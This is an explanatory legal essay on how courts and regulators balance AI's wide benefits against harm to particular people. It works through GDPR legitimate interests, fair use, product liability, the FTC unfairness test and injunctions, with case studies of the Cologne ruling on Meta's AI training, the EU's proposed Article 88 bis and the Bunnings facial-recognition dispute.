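# How courts and regulators weigh the wide benefits of AI against harm to particular people

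## The tests used to weigh benefit against harm

Courts and regulators weigh the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) against its harms mainly under data protection, copyright, product liability and consumer protection law. Few of the rules mention AI. Legislators and judges developed them for older problems such as police files, video recorders, power tools and high-pressure selling, and lawyers now argue over how they apply to chatbots, face-recognition cameras and the copying of books to train language models.

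In a typical dispute, a particular person complains of an injury. An author may find that a company copied her books, a shopper may learn that a camera scanned his face, or a family may lose a child who had confided in a chatbot. The company replies that its system does a great deal of good elsewhere, for students, patients, drivers or the economy. This is a diffuse benefit, meaning one spread thinly over many people, often in the future, with no single identifiable recipient. The injury is a concrete harm, meaning one that falls on an identifiable person or rights holder who can describe it and usually prove it.

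Most of the law in this field consists of balancing tests, under which a judge or regulator weighs competing interests instead of applying a fixed prohibition or permission. When a benefit is spread across many people, a lot depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient, because evidence about gains to unnamed people tends to be limited. It also matters whether a defendant can count gains to people who have no dealings with either party.

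A claimed benefit can be weak in four ways. A company that copied novels without permission to train a language model might defend itself by pointing to medical research that the model may speed up. That benefit would go to future patients, few of whom are the novelists who bear the loss. It is years away, while the copying has already happened. It may never arrive, since most candidate drugs fail. And it may not depend on the copying, because a model trained on licensed text and scientific papers might do the medical work equally well. A benefit can have one of these weaknesses without the others. A driver-assistance system that already prevents crashes has a present and likely benefit, but its maker may be unable to show that the benefit depends on the particular feature that killed someone.

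### Total and marginal comparison

In a total comparison, the judge weighs all the product's benefits against all its harms. In a marginal comparison, the judge weighs only what the challenged feature or act adds. The two can give opposite answers on the same facts. Which one a court should use depends on whether the benefit requires the challenged act.

Suppose a product gives a million users $50 of value each a year and causes five injuries a year, each costing $2 million. A safer design exists that would cost each user an extra $3 a year and prevent four of the five injuries.

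| Per year | Design as sold | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users | $50 million | $47 million |
| Cost of injuries | $10 million | $2 million |
| Net gain | $40 million | $45 million |

The product passes a test that compares totals, because its $50 million benefit exceeds its $10 million harm. It fails a marginal test, which considers only the maker's decision to leave out the safer design, because that decision saved users $3 million but caused $8 million of injury.

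In general, the safer design is worth having when *n* × *c* is less than *k* × *L*, where *n* is the number of users, *c* is the extra cost per user, *k* is the number of injuries prevented and *L* is the loss per injury. The formula leaves out the $50 a year that the product is worth to each user, so raising that figure to $5,000 would make the total comparison look a hundred times better without changing the marginal one. The maker could defend its design by showing that the safer one costs more than $8 per user, or that it prevents only one injury instead of four. American judges have reasoned this way since at least 1947, when Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of injury multiplied by the loss.

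The total comparison is still useful where nobody can make the product safer, or where the plaintiff asks a court to take it off the market. The choice is then between the product as it stands and no product, so the whole $50 million counts. Much of the argument in real cases is therefore about what exactly is being challenged, since a defendant gains by describing it as the whole system and a plaintiff by describing it as one setting. Both comparisons also add up gains and losses across different people. In this example, five people lose $2 million each so that the others can save $3 each. Some legal scholars object to adding up gains and losses in this way.

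### European proportionality

European judges use proportionality to decide whether a public authority may limit a fundamental right such as privacy. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out the test for EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights applies a similar one when it examines whether an interference with private life was "necessary in a democratic society".

Judges consider the requirements in a fixed order. The measure must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others, and be capable of advancing that aim. It must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive measure would serve the aim equally well. Finally, the judge compares the seriousness of the intrusion with the importance of the aim, and a measure that does more harm than good fails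 even if no less intrusive one exists.

An authority that limits a person's right has to justify doing so. Benefits to other people count fully, since the aim is nearly always a public one. For example, a police force that scans faces in a shopping street justifies this by the safety of everyone who walks there. Its difficulty is more often in showing that the scanning makes the street safer.

The necessity step resembles a marginal comparison, but it considers only alternatives that work equally well. In the invented example, the safer design costs $3 more per user, so the maker could argue that it is not an equal alternative and the step does not apply. That would help the maker little, because the judge would still have to weigh $3 million against four serious injuries in the final step, which compares the intrusion with the aim.

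### Legitimate interests under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires at least one of six legal grounds, such as consent, for any use of personal data. A developer who collects text from millions of web pages cannot practically ask everyone named there for consent, so private companies often rely instead on legitimate interests. This ground, in Article 6(1)(f), allows the use of personal data if the use passes a necessity test and a balancing test.

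The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) give the current official reading of that ground. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, is the body in which the national data protection authorities agree on common guidance, and it adopted the final text on 10 November 2026. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, which the GDPR calls the controller, has to satisfy three conditions, and should assess and document them before it starts:

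- The controller, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective".
- The controller needs the personal data for that interest. If some means less restrictive of people's rights would reasonably achieve the interest just as effectively, the controller may not rely on this ground.
- The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not override the interest. This is the balancing step, and it takes in the nature and source of the interest, the impact on those people, what they could reasonably expect, and any extra safeguards.

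In a December opinion, the EDPB (2024) had already applied the same steps to AI models. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, extend them to scraping web pages for training. A developer could strengthen its case in the balancing test with safeguards such as leaving out certain sources, collecting only freely accessible data, deleting or anonymising personal data early, and limiting the risk that a model memorises and repeats its training data.

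Claims of broad benefit face their main obstacle at the first step, when the controller has to name its interest. In the October 2024 consultation draft of its general guidelines, the EDPB gave the example of a neighbourhood watch group that wanted to install street cameras "for the greater good of society". The board found this interest too vague to assess because the group had not identified a specific safety problem. In another example, a newspaper kept a database of former subscribers in case it ever launched a new magazine. Because it had no concrete plan for one, its interest was hypothetical and therefore not legitimate. An AI company that justified its training data by the progress of humanity would invite both objections, which it would avoid by naming a feature it was building now.

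Benefits to third parties can count because Article 6(1)(f) covers their interests, but under the draft the controller's interest should generally relate to its own activities. The board relied on an EU Court of Justice ruling that a commercial company cannot, in principle, invoke an interest in helping the police detect crime to justify its own data processing, even though that interest is legitimate in itself.

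The final version is more favorable to controllers. In *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, Wery (2026), a Belgian lawyer, reads it as a softening of the board's position. The balance must now include a processing operation's positive effects and the safeguards that the GDPR already imposes, and interests can differ in weight. The burden of proof stays with the controller. But according to Wery, regulators should not unduly replace a controller's assessment with their own where the controller acted reasonably, though how far that restraint goes remains unclear. If someone objects to the use of their data, Article 21 also obliges the controller to show compelling grounds for continuing.

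For some data, passing the balancing test is not enough. The GDPR in principle prohibits the use of special categories of data, which include health information, political opinions and biometric data that identify a person, unless an exception in Article 9 applies. A controller without an exception cannot rely on legitimate interests alone, however large the public benefit. Under the scraping draft, developers who pick up such data incidentally and take measures against collecting or spreading it may be allowed to proceed, case by case.

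### Fair use in US copyright law

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work, and fair use is the main American defence to a claim of unlicensed copying. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act a court considers four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- the amount and substantiality of the portion used;
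- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. Much of the argument under the purpose factor is about whether the copying is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new. Transformative use favours the defendant. Because fair use is a defence, the defendant must prove it. Juries may find the underlying facts, such as how much the defendant copied or whether the copying harmed the market for the original, but judges decide whether those facts amount to fair use.

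The statute does not list public benefit as a factor, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (April 2021) is the authority for counting it. Google had built its Android phone system using about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle acquired when it bought Java's maker, Sun. The lines were "declaring code", the labels that programmers use to call up ready-made tasks. Google copied them so that programmers who already knew Java could write for Android, and wrote its own code to carry out the tasks.

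The Court found that all four factors favored Google. It considered declaring code further from the core of copyright than most software, because such code is tied to ideas that nobody can own. It found the use transformative because Google had brought a system made for desktop and laptop computers to smartphones. Google had copied 0.4 percent of the 2.86 million lines in the Java interface, and the Court accepted its purpose as valid.

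The Court held that the copyright owner's loss was only part of the analysis of market effects. "[W]e must take into account the public benefits the copying will likely produce", the majority wrote. It asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with the creation of new expression, and how important they are compared with the money the owner probably lost. It added that these questions are not always relevant to fair use, even for software.

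In Google v. Oracle, the Court counted benefits to third parties, but only fairly specific ones. It reasoned that enforcing Oracle's copyright would give Oracle alone control over the declaring code and so limit the creativity of future programs. It did not credit Google with the general usefulness of smartphones. This approach comes close to comparing the world with the copying to the world without it. The evidence for that comparison was unusually good, because a jury had heard testimony that Sun was poorly placed to succeed in smartphones whether or not Google copied the code.

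The Supreme Court was more generous on whether Google needed to copy so much. The lower appeals court had concluded that 170 lines would have been enough to make Android compatible with the Java language. The Supreme Court said this view of Google's aim was too narrow, because Google wanted to let programmers use all their acquired skills. A defendant who persuades the court to describe its aim broadly can much more easily show that the benefit depends on the copying.

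### Defective design

In American product liability law, a person injured by a product can sue its maker for a design defect without proving carelessness. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes the two main tests for such a defect, which vary by state and are sometimes combined. Courts must also decide whether software is a "product", and several have recently decided that it is.

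Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the plaintiff proves that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Benefits to the user or anyone else do not count, so a defendant who can show large social benefits will usually prefer the risk-benefit test.

Under the risk-utility test, a court considers whether the reduction in risk from a safer, feasible design would have outweighed the lost usefulness and added expense. The plaintiff normally has the burden of proof, and must identify the alternative design and show that the actual design was a substantial factor in causing the injury. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, is an important exception. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden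 to the maker, who must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

In some states, courts can count a product's benefits to people other than its user. New York courts use seven factors, and the first is the product's usefulness to the public as a whole, separate from its usefulness to the individual user. The others include the likelihood of injury, the availability of a safer design, the possibility of making the product safer while keeping it functional and reasonably priced, the user's awareness of the danger, and the maker's ability to spread the cost of safety improvements. A defendant can cite the product's total benefit under the first factor, but the factors about safer designs direct the court to compare the product with a safer version of it.

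O'Neill and Damsky illustrate how this might work for AI with a hypothetical in which a health insurer's automated system refuses or delays approval for an urgent heart procedure and the patient dies. The insurer could point to faster and cheaper claims handling for all its customers. The family would answer that the insurer could have had a doctor review high-risk cases. If the court accepts that as the alternative design, it weighs only the cost of those reviews against the risk of death.

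### The FTC's unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In the 1970s it read "unfair" broadly. An FTC official wrote in 2003 that the agency had used the word to legislate against perceived violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC (1980) narrowed its reading in a letter to two senators, and in 1994 Congress wrote the core of that letter into the statute.

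Section 45(n), in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, allows the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may use public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for its finding.

The limits apply to the agency's own power, so the FTC must prove every element, including that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. A company that claims benefits will in practice want to offer evidence of them, but if the evidence is balanced or missing, the agency loses. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a gap in the evidence counts against the company.

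Benefits to people other than those harmed count if they go to consumers or to competition. The FTC's 1980 letter ties these benefits to the challenged conduct, describing them as benefits that the sales practice "also produces". For example, a seller who leaves out complex technical data makes comparison harder for buyers but may lower the price. The agency also said it would consider the costs of its own remedy, including "reduced incentives to innovation". AI companies can use that phrase to argue that future and uncertain gains should count, while the letter excludes "trivial or merely speculative" harms. But a footnote says that a small injury to a large number of people may be substantial, and so may a significant risk of concrete harm.

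### Injunctions

A plaintiff who wants to stop an AI system, and not only collect damages, needs an injunction. A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops conduct before trial, on provisional evidence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Because the harm must be likely and not merely possible, the test is hard to meet for anyone who fears a rare disaster.

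Under the public-interest factor, benefits to people outside the case count whatever the claim is about. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict naval sonar exercises that they said injured whales. The Court held that the public interest in a well-trained navy outweighed the groups' alleged injury, even if it was irreparable. The EU Court of Justice uses a similar test for interim measures. The applicant must show a plausible case and urgency, and the judge then weighs the interests on each side.

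A plaintiff who wins at trial does not automatically get an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the plaintiff must show irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships justifies an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A judge can therefore find the defendant liable and award damages but refuse to stop the product. In the invented example, damages for the five injured people would total $10 million a year, or $10 per user, leaving each user with $40 of value. The maker would also have a financial reason to adopt the safer design, since spending $3 million on it would save $8 million in damages.

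## Meta's use of public posts to train AI: the Cologne ruling and the GDPR

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to train AI on its European users' public posts without asking for consent. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, and on 23 May 2025 the court refused (case 15 UKl 2/25). It held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR. The court was one of the first in Germany to examine in detail whether a company may train AI on personal data without consent.

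Meta had first announced the training in June 2024. It postponed the start after objections from consumer groups and from the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced a revised plan to begin training on 27 May. It would use content that adults had made public, such as profile pictures, comments, marketplace reviews and posts on public Instagram accounts. It would also use people's interactions with its AI features, known as flywheel data. The Irish regulator did not prohibit the plan but told Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards worked.

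The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for a preliminary injunction on 12 May, limited to the public posts. The court heard the parties on 22 May and ruled the next day. Under the GDPR Meta had to show that it needed the data, but because the proceedings were urgent, German law only required it to make the facts credible, meaning slightly more likely to be true than not. The judges examined the law summarily and could not refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. The German law firm Loschelder (2025) pointed out that the ruling was final in those proceedings, so any fuller examination would need a separate trial.

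### Meta's commercial interest

The court first considered whether Meta was pursuing a legitimate interest, relying on the EU Court of Justice's *KNLTB* ruling of 4 October 2024. KNLTB, the Dutch tennis association, had sold its members' details to two sponsors, one of them a gambling company. The Dutch regulator fined the association, arguing that only an interest laid down in law could be legitimate. The EU Court of Justice held instead that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. The interest must still be clearly stated and present, as the EDPB's guidelines also require.

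Meta met these conditions by describing the product it wanted to offer, a conversational assistant adapted to regional customs that would answer questions in chats, help people plan a holiday, draft texts and create images and audio. Because training was due to start within days, the court found that the interest was a present one. The Hamburg data protection authority, which spoke at the hearing, agreed that AI training could be a legitimate interest, as the EDPB had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024.

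Meta passed this step easily by naming a specific product it wanted to sell. It did not have to show that the assistant would benefit anyone else. The neighbourhood watch group in the EDPB's example failed because it appealed to the good of society.

### Why anonymised or smaller data was not enough

The consumer association argued that Meta could have built its assistant in less intrusive ways, by training on anonymised data, on synthetic (computer-generated) data, or on flywheel data alone. The association also argued that Meta had to justify every data point and had not done so.

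The court found none of these alternatives good enough. It accepted as credible Meta's statement that large models need very large and varied datasets that reflect regional differences. According to the legal newsletter of DFN (2025), Germany's research network, the judges also accepted that flywheel and synthetic data would not suffice and that full anonymisation would greatly reduce the value of the posts. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, Meta successfully argued that the alternatives would lead to an "inferior product". The judges rejected the demand to justify each data point because nobody could meet it. They reasoned that if the EDPB accepted legitimate interests as a possible ground for AI training, courts should not attach conditions that made it unusable.

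The court also considered whether Meta could scrape the open web instead, which some legal scholars describe as the most effective way to collect training data. It held that scraping would intrude more on people's rights, since Meta's safeguards would not apply, and would not supply the regional data Meta wanted.

Because Meta described regional adaptation as part of its aim, its own users' posts were very hard to replace with anything that would work equally well. The court found it more likely than not that Meta needed them for this purpose. But Meta had already launched its assistant in Europe in March 2025, before this training, so an injunction would have delayed only an improvement to it. The size of that improvement was a question for technical experts. The court ruled within eleven days of the application, which was hardly enough time to settle that question, and accepted Meta's account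 as plausible.

The Hamburg authority had been more sceptical before the hearing, when it opened urgent proceedings to keep Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three more months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). At the hearing, it accepted that Meta needed user data in principle and questioned the necessity only of especially intrusive items, such as vehicle number plates and credit card numbers. This is a marginal comparison applied to the data themselves, since an assistant can learn how people in Cologne write without learning anyone's card number. The court considered that Meta had answered the point by removing direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, before training. Nobody disputed that this fell short of full anonymisation. Hamburg dropped its proceedings after the ruling.

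Another alternative is to ask for consent. In *KNLTB*, the EU Court of Justice observed that the tennis association could have told its members about the plan and asked whether they agreed. The Cologne judges remarked, when discussing sensitive data, that consent is often hard to obtain with reasonable effort. That is plainly true of people who merely appear in someone else's photograph, but it is less convincing for Meta's own users, whom Meta contacted by email and in its apps about the opt-out. Meta could have used the same messages to ask for permission. It would probably have ended up with far less data, and a court would then have had to decide whether a smaller set from willing users was an equally suitable alternative.

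### How the court weighed the effects on users

In the balancing step, the court mainly considered how the training would affect the people concerned and whether they could reasonably have expected it.

In weighing the harms, the Cologne judges counted only the effects of the training itself. They acknowledged that people might later use the assistant for disinformation or manipulation, but held that these harms were not yet sufficiently foreseeable and that victims could take separate action. They did not limit the benefits in the same way, because they counted Meta's interest in offering the finished assistant. There was some reason for the difference, since Meta was about to build the assistant and nobody could say which misuses would follow. Even so, this approach will usually favour a controller with a definite product plan.

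The court rated the harm from training as low. The posts were already public and could be found with a search engine, so further exposure was unlikely to bring new social or professional consequences. A trained model also consists of numerical parameters rather than an archive of posts. The judges accepted that models sometimes memorise and reproduce personal data, that very many people would use this one, and that information is hard to delete from a model after training. But they thought reproduction unlikely, because details that appear only once tend to disappear in the mass of data. Meta also told them that it would leave removed data out of later training runs, so that the information would fade.

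The court gave the opt-out a lot of weight. Users had about six weeks to object through a form, and they could also keep their posts out of the training by making them non-public. The association reported cases in which objecting had not worked. Meta answered with a sworn statement that its objection process worked, apart from the usual error rate, and the court treated the reported failures as isolated. The court conceded two gaps. Only the account holder could object, so a person who appeared in someone else's post could not, and no one could object on behalf of pages belonging to schools, nurseries and companies. The judges said they had taken into account that adults and institutions also post pictures of children.

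The court was stricter with Meta on users' expectations. It held that users had reason to expect AI training only from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Before then, most people did not know that AI systems need huge amounts of training data. Other companies' web scraping could not create a legitimate expectation, since it might itself be unlawful. Users also could not have inferred the plan from general notices about improving Meta's products. The Hamburg authority distinguished improving an existing service from building a separate AI model for anyone to use, and would have preferred to date the expectation from 27 May 2025.

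The court therefore reached the same result for three groups of data by different routes.

| Data | Could people expect the training? | Could they prevent it? | Main reason Meta won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own public posts from 26 June 2024 | Yes | Yes | They published freely, knowing of Meta's plan |
| Users' own earlier public posts | No | Yes | The opt-out worked, and Meta's interest was very weighty |
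| Information about people in other users' accounts | The court did not rely on this | No | The intrusion was slight, and Meta's interest was very weighty |

The third group had the weakest protection, and the result for them rests almost entirely on the court's view that the risk was low.

### Whose benefit the court counted

The judges treated the benefit differently depending on when the posts were made. For posts from June 2024 onwards, they noted that Meta had stressed the assistant's usefulness to a broad public, but found that it mainly served economic purposes rather than the common good. They gave no weight to the wide benefit and still found for Meta, because its private interest outweighed the interests of users who could have expected the training.

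For the other two groups, the court described Meta's interest as very weighty and also took society's interest into account, relying on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. A recital to the Act states the aim of making Europe a world leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. The court held that it had to consider this aim when weighing Meta's interest, and that a ban on the training would strike at the core of that interest.

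The judges therefore had a legislative aim, but little evidence that this training would advance it. They had only Meta's description of the assistant and its account of why it needed regional data. The judgment does not estimate how many people would benefit from the better version, or by how much. It is also not obvious that an American company's use of European posts brings Europe closer to leadership in AI, and one could read the words "trustworthy and ethical" as a reason to protect users more carefully. In the final step, the court also stopped considering the marginal benefit of particular data and weighed Meta's whole interest in training on user data against the intrusion. A narrower comparison would have weighed the gain from, for example, the earlier posts or the photographs of non-users against the harm of using them.

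A July 2023 decision of the EU Court of Justice about Meta's personalised advertising would have supported a more sceptical approach. The court doubted that an interest in improving products could override users' rights where the processing was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it, especially if the user was a child. Training on posts from before June 2024 fits that description fairly well. However, Meta's advertising business built profiles of individuals, while the training put partly de-identified text into an unstructured dataset. The Cologne judges relied on that difference elsewhere in the ruling, when they rejected the association's claim under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

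### Sensitive data

The hardest legal question concerned special categories of data, such as health information, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects regardless of the balancing test. The judges were certain that the dataset would contain such data, and the EU Court of Justice had held that Article 9's ban on processing covers a mixed dataset if it includes even one sensitive item that has not been separated out.

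Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The court applied this exception to users who had posted about their own health or politics on a public account. It could not do the same for people whom others had posted about, because nobody can waive this protection on another's behalf. For these people, the court relied on a 2019 judgment of the EU Court of Justice on search engines, under which an operator has to comply with the ban only after a person asks it to remove a result. The Cologne judges reasoned that the ban applies to AI training in the same way if the developer is not seeking out sensitive data, so Meta may use such a post until the person mentioned in it objects.

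The court supported this by pointing to the consequences of a literal reading of Article 9. Large datasets always contain some sensitive data, it reasoned, so such a reading would make it impossible to train generative AI in the EU. Lawmakers could not have intended that, because they wanted Europe to lead in AI and wrote in the AI Act that such models need vast amounts of text and images. Here the court went beyond weighing AI's wide benefits against the harm and relied on them to narrow a prohibition. The argument also assumes that lawmakers noticed the conflict and meant their silence to settle it, but they may equally have left it unresolved. The court said that in a full trial it would consider asking the EU Court of Justice.

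Lawyers and regulators disagreed about this part of the ruling. Freshfields, in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), found the reasoning compelling and argued that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. The German lawyer Moos (2025) agreed that Article 9 needs limits but thought the court's argument stood on "thin ice". Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

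In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein signalled that it would have decided the point differently. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, had asked it to stop the same training. The court rejected the application on 12 August because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. In brief remarks on the substance, which did not decide the case, the judges indicated that it is generally unlawful to process sensitive data about people who are not on the platform and whose details a registered user has uploaded, as DFN reports. They made no exception for unintended collection. According to Moos, they also thought that if a model outputs personal data, the model contains that data. That view is harder to reconcile with the Cologne court's description of a model as mere parameters.

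### Guidance from the EDPB and the French regulator

Regulators have given broadly similar guidance but left more room for public benefits than the Cologne court did. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that whether legitimate interests can justify AI training depends on the case. It gave a conversational assistant for users as an example of an interest that may be legitimate, and told authorities to ask whether a developer could reach its aim with less personal data, including by using synthetic or anonymised data. The board mentioned benefits as well as risks in the balancing step, since an AI model may help people find information, reach essential services or avoid harmful content. Its factors for judging people's expectations included whether the data were public, how the person was connected to the controller, and what privacy settings the service offered. The Cologne judges followed that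 list closely. They gave the opinion great weight because the Irish regulator had requested it with Meta's project in view, although the board had not assessed the project itself.

The French regulator, CNIL, published guidance on legitimate interests and AI development in June 2025, a few weeks after the Cologne ruling. It too accepts commercial interests, such as offering a chatbot or improving a product, as legitimate in principle. It asks developers to consider how large the expected benefits are, such as better healthcare, and who will receive them, including users and society at large. It also suggests safeguards, including a right to object before training starts without giving a reason. Under this guidance, developers have a reason to present any evidence of public benefit, but one with a purely commercial case can still succeed by protecting people well.

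### The Council's proposed GDPR article

The Cologne judges had to rely on a general clause in the GDPR and hints in the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a more explicit rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The rule, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests.

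Member states changed their minds about the article during 2026. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported it if the law included safeguards. Member states nevertheless removed it from a compromise text dated 15 April. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Latvia had objected that rules for a single technology undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. The idea returned in the text of 21 May, and Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, list it among the main additions.

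On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position. The article, now called Article 88 bis, covers both the development and the operation of an AI system or model. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that it would allow a company to process personal data for these purposes without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Because the article refers to that provision, the necessity and balancing tests remain. Whatever legal ground they use, companies would have to take protective measures and respect the right to object under Article 21.

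The Council proposes a narrow exception for sensitive data that a company did not deliberately collect and that remain in a training set only incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This would settle the question that divided the judges in Cologne and Schleswig-Holstein, largely in favour of developers, although the duty to protect the data would no longer depend on a request from the person affected.

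Supporters of the article mainly argue that it would provide legal certainty. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, but the practice is contested, and national courts may differ. A single text would spare companies the risk of winning in one country and losing in another. Freshfields also warned, in its comment on the Cologne ruling, that a ban would significantly weaken Europe as a technology hub. Both arguments concern the whole industry, and nobody has yet shown how much European AI development the present uncertainty prevents.

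The most prominent opponent is noyb, the Vienna privacy group that Max Schrems founded. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group objects that the article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, including material they posted decades ago. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data and most European firms cannot match them. It also says the Council's safeguards add nothing, because the duties in Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, on objections and on organising compliance, would apply anyway.

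That last objection is largely right for companies that rely on legitimate interests, because Article 21 already binds them. The reference would add something only where a company relied on another ground. Article 21 is also weaker than the opt-out that helped Meta in Cologne, since a person who objects must give reasons connected with their own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. The Commission's proposal had offered an unconditional right to object.

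noyb goes further, though, and says that the article would make AI processing lawful automatically. Cornelißen reads the text differently, and so does Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, who reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. On that reading, a company could still lose the balance. The Cologne ruling nonetheless gives some reason to take noyb's concern seriously. The judges there increased the weight of Meta's interest because of one sentence about European leadership in a recital to a different law. A court that found AI development named in the GDPR itself could easily treat that as a further reason to side with the developer, even though the article formally leaves the balance open.

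Another part of the Council's position could remove some training data from the balancing test. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal of the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. The October text keeps the existing definition, but under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. An AI developer who bought such data and could not identify anyone would not need a legitimate interest to use them.

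Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German government's main reported complaint was about the protection of trade secrets, so its vote is weak evidence of its view on the AI article. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament, Council and Commission will then negotiate a common text in a trilogue, and both Parliament and Council must adopt it before it becomes law. Any part of the article may change before then. In the meantime, developers depend on the current Article 6(1)(f), and the EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether it covers this kind of training.

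## Facial recognition in shops and by police

Live facial recognition turns the faces of people who walk into a shop or along a street into biometric data. These people have only shown their faces, whereas most of the people whose posts Meta used had chosen to publish them. Retailers and police forces defend the practice on the grounds that it benefits public safety. To recognise one known offender, a camera has to scan everyone who passes, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

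The software converts measurements of each face into a string of numbers and compares it with those for people on a watchlist. If two strings are similar enough, staff receive an alert. The operator chooses how similar they must be. A looser setting produces more false alarms, and a stricter one misses more people on the list.

### Bunnings

Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware chain, scanned the faces of people entering its stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. The *Bunnings determination* by the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), puts the number of stores at 63 and the number of people at "likely hundreds of thousands". The tribunal that later reviewed the case counted up to 62 stores. The software compared each face with a database of people whom Bunnings considered a risk, for example because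 of past crime or violence. If it found no match, it deleted the data, on average after 4.17 milliseconds.

Under Australia's Privacy Act, a company needs consent to collect biometric information for automated identification, unless an exception applies. Bunnings had no consent and relied mainly on an exception for dealing with unlawful activity. To use it, a company must have reason to suspect unlawful activity connected with its business and must reasonably believe that collecting the information is necessary for appropriate action. "Necessary" means more than helpful but less than indispensable. To decide whether the belief was reasonable, the regulator considers how suitable the system was, what less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit.

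In October 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that the exception did not apply. She accepted that Bunnings meant well and that the technology may have been efficient and cheap. But she called it "the most intrusive option" because it interfered with the privacy of everyone who entered, not only that of high-risk individuals (OAIC, *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*). Bunnings (2024) replied that it had appropriately balanced its privacy obligations against the need to protect staff and customers, and asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to consider the matter afresh.

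On 4 February 2026 the Tribunal decided the main point in Bunnings' favour. Information Age's *Bunnings gets go ahead for facial surveillance* reports the evidence. A manager in Box Hill, Melbourne, described threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days on average, and a manager in Broadmeadows estimated about one violent, threatening or aggressive incident a day. Bunnings calculated that the top 10 percent of offenders caused at least 66 percent of its theft losses. But its security manager, Alexander MacDonald, conceded that people outside the database committed the "vast majority" of security incidents, and that the system did not work on anyone who covered their face.

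This evidence showed the problem more clearly than it showed that the cameras helped. The 66 percent figure shows that stopping a few people could prevent a lot of theft, but not how much theft the cameras prevented. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons' commentary *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, the Tribunal considered the system effective partly because it had produced a significant number of matches and alerts. An alert means only that the software has recognised someone, and whether anyone was safer depends on what the staff did next. A comparison with similar stores without the cameras would have been better evidence that they worked.

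The Tribunal asked less of Bunnings than Kind had, so Bunnings did not need better evidence. *Bunnings v OAIC*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says Kind appears to have treated "reasonable belief" as requiring proof. The Tribunal held that it only had to decide whether Bunnings' view was reasonably open to the company, not which view was more persuasive. People can reasonably disagree about a security measure whose effect nobody has measured.

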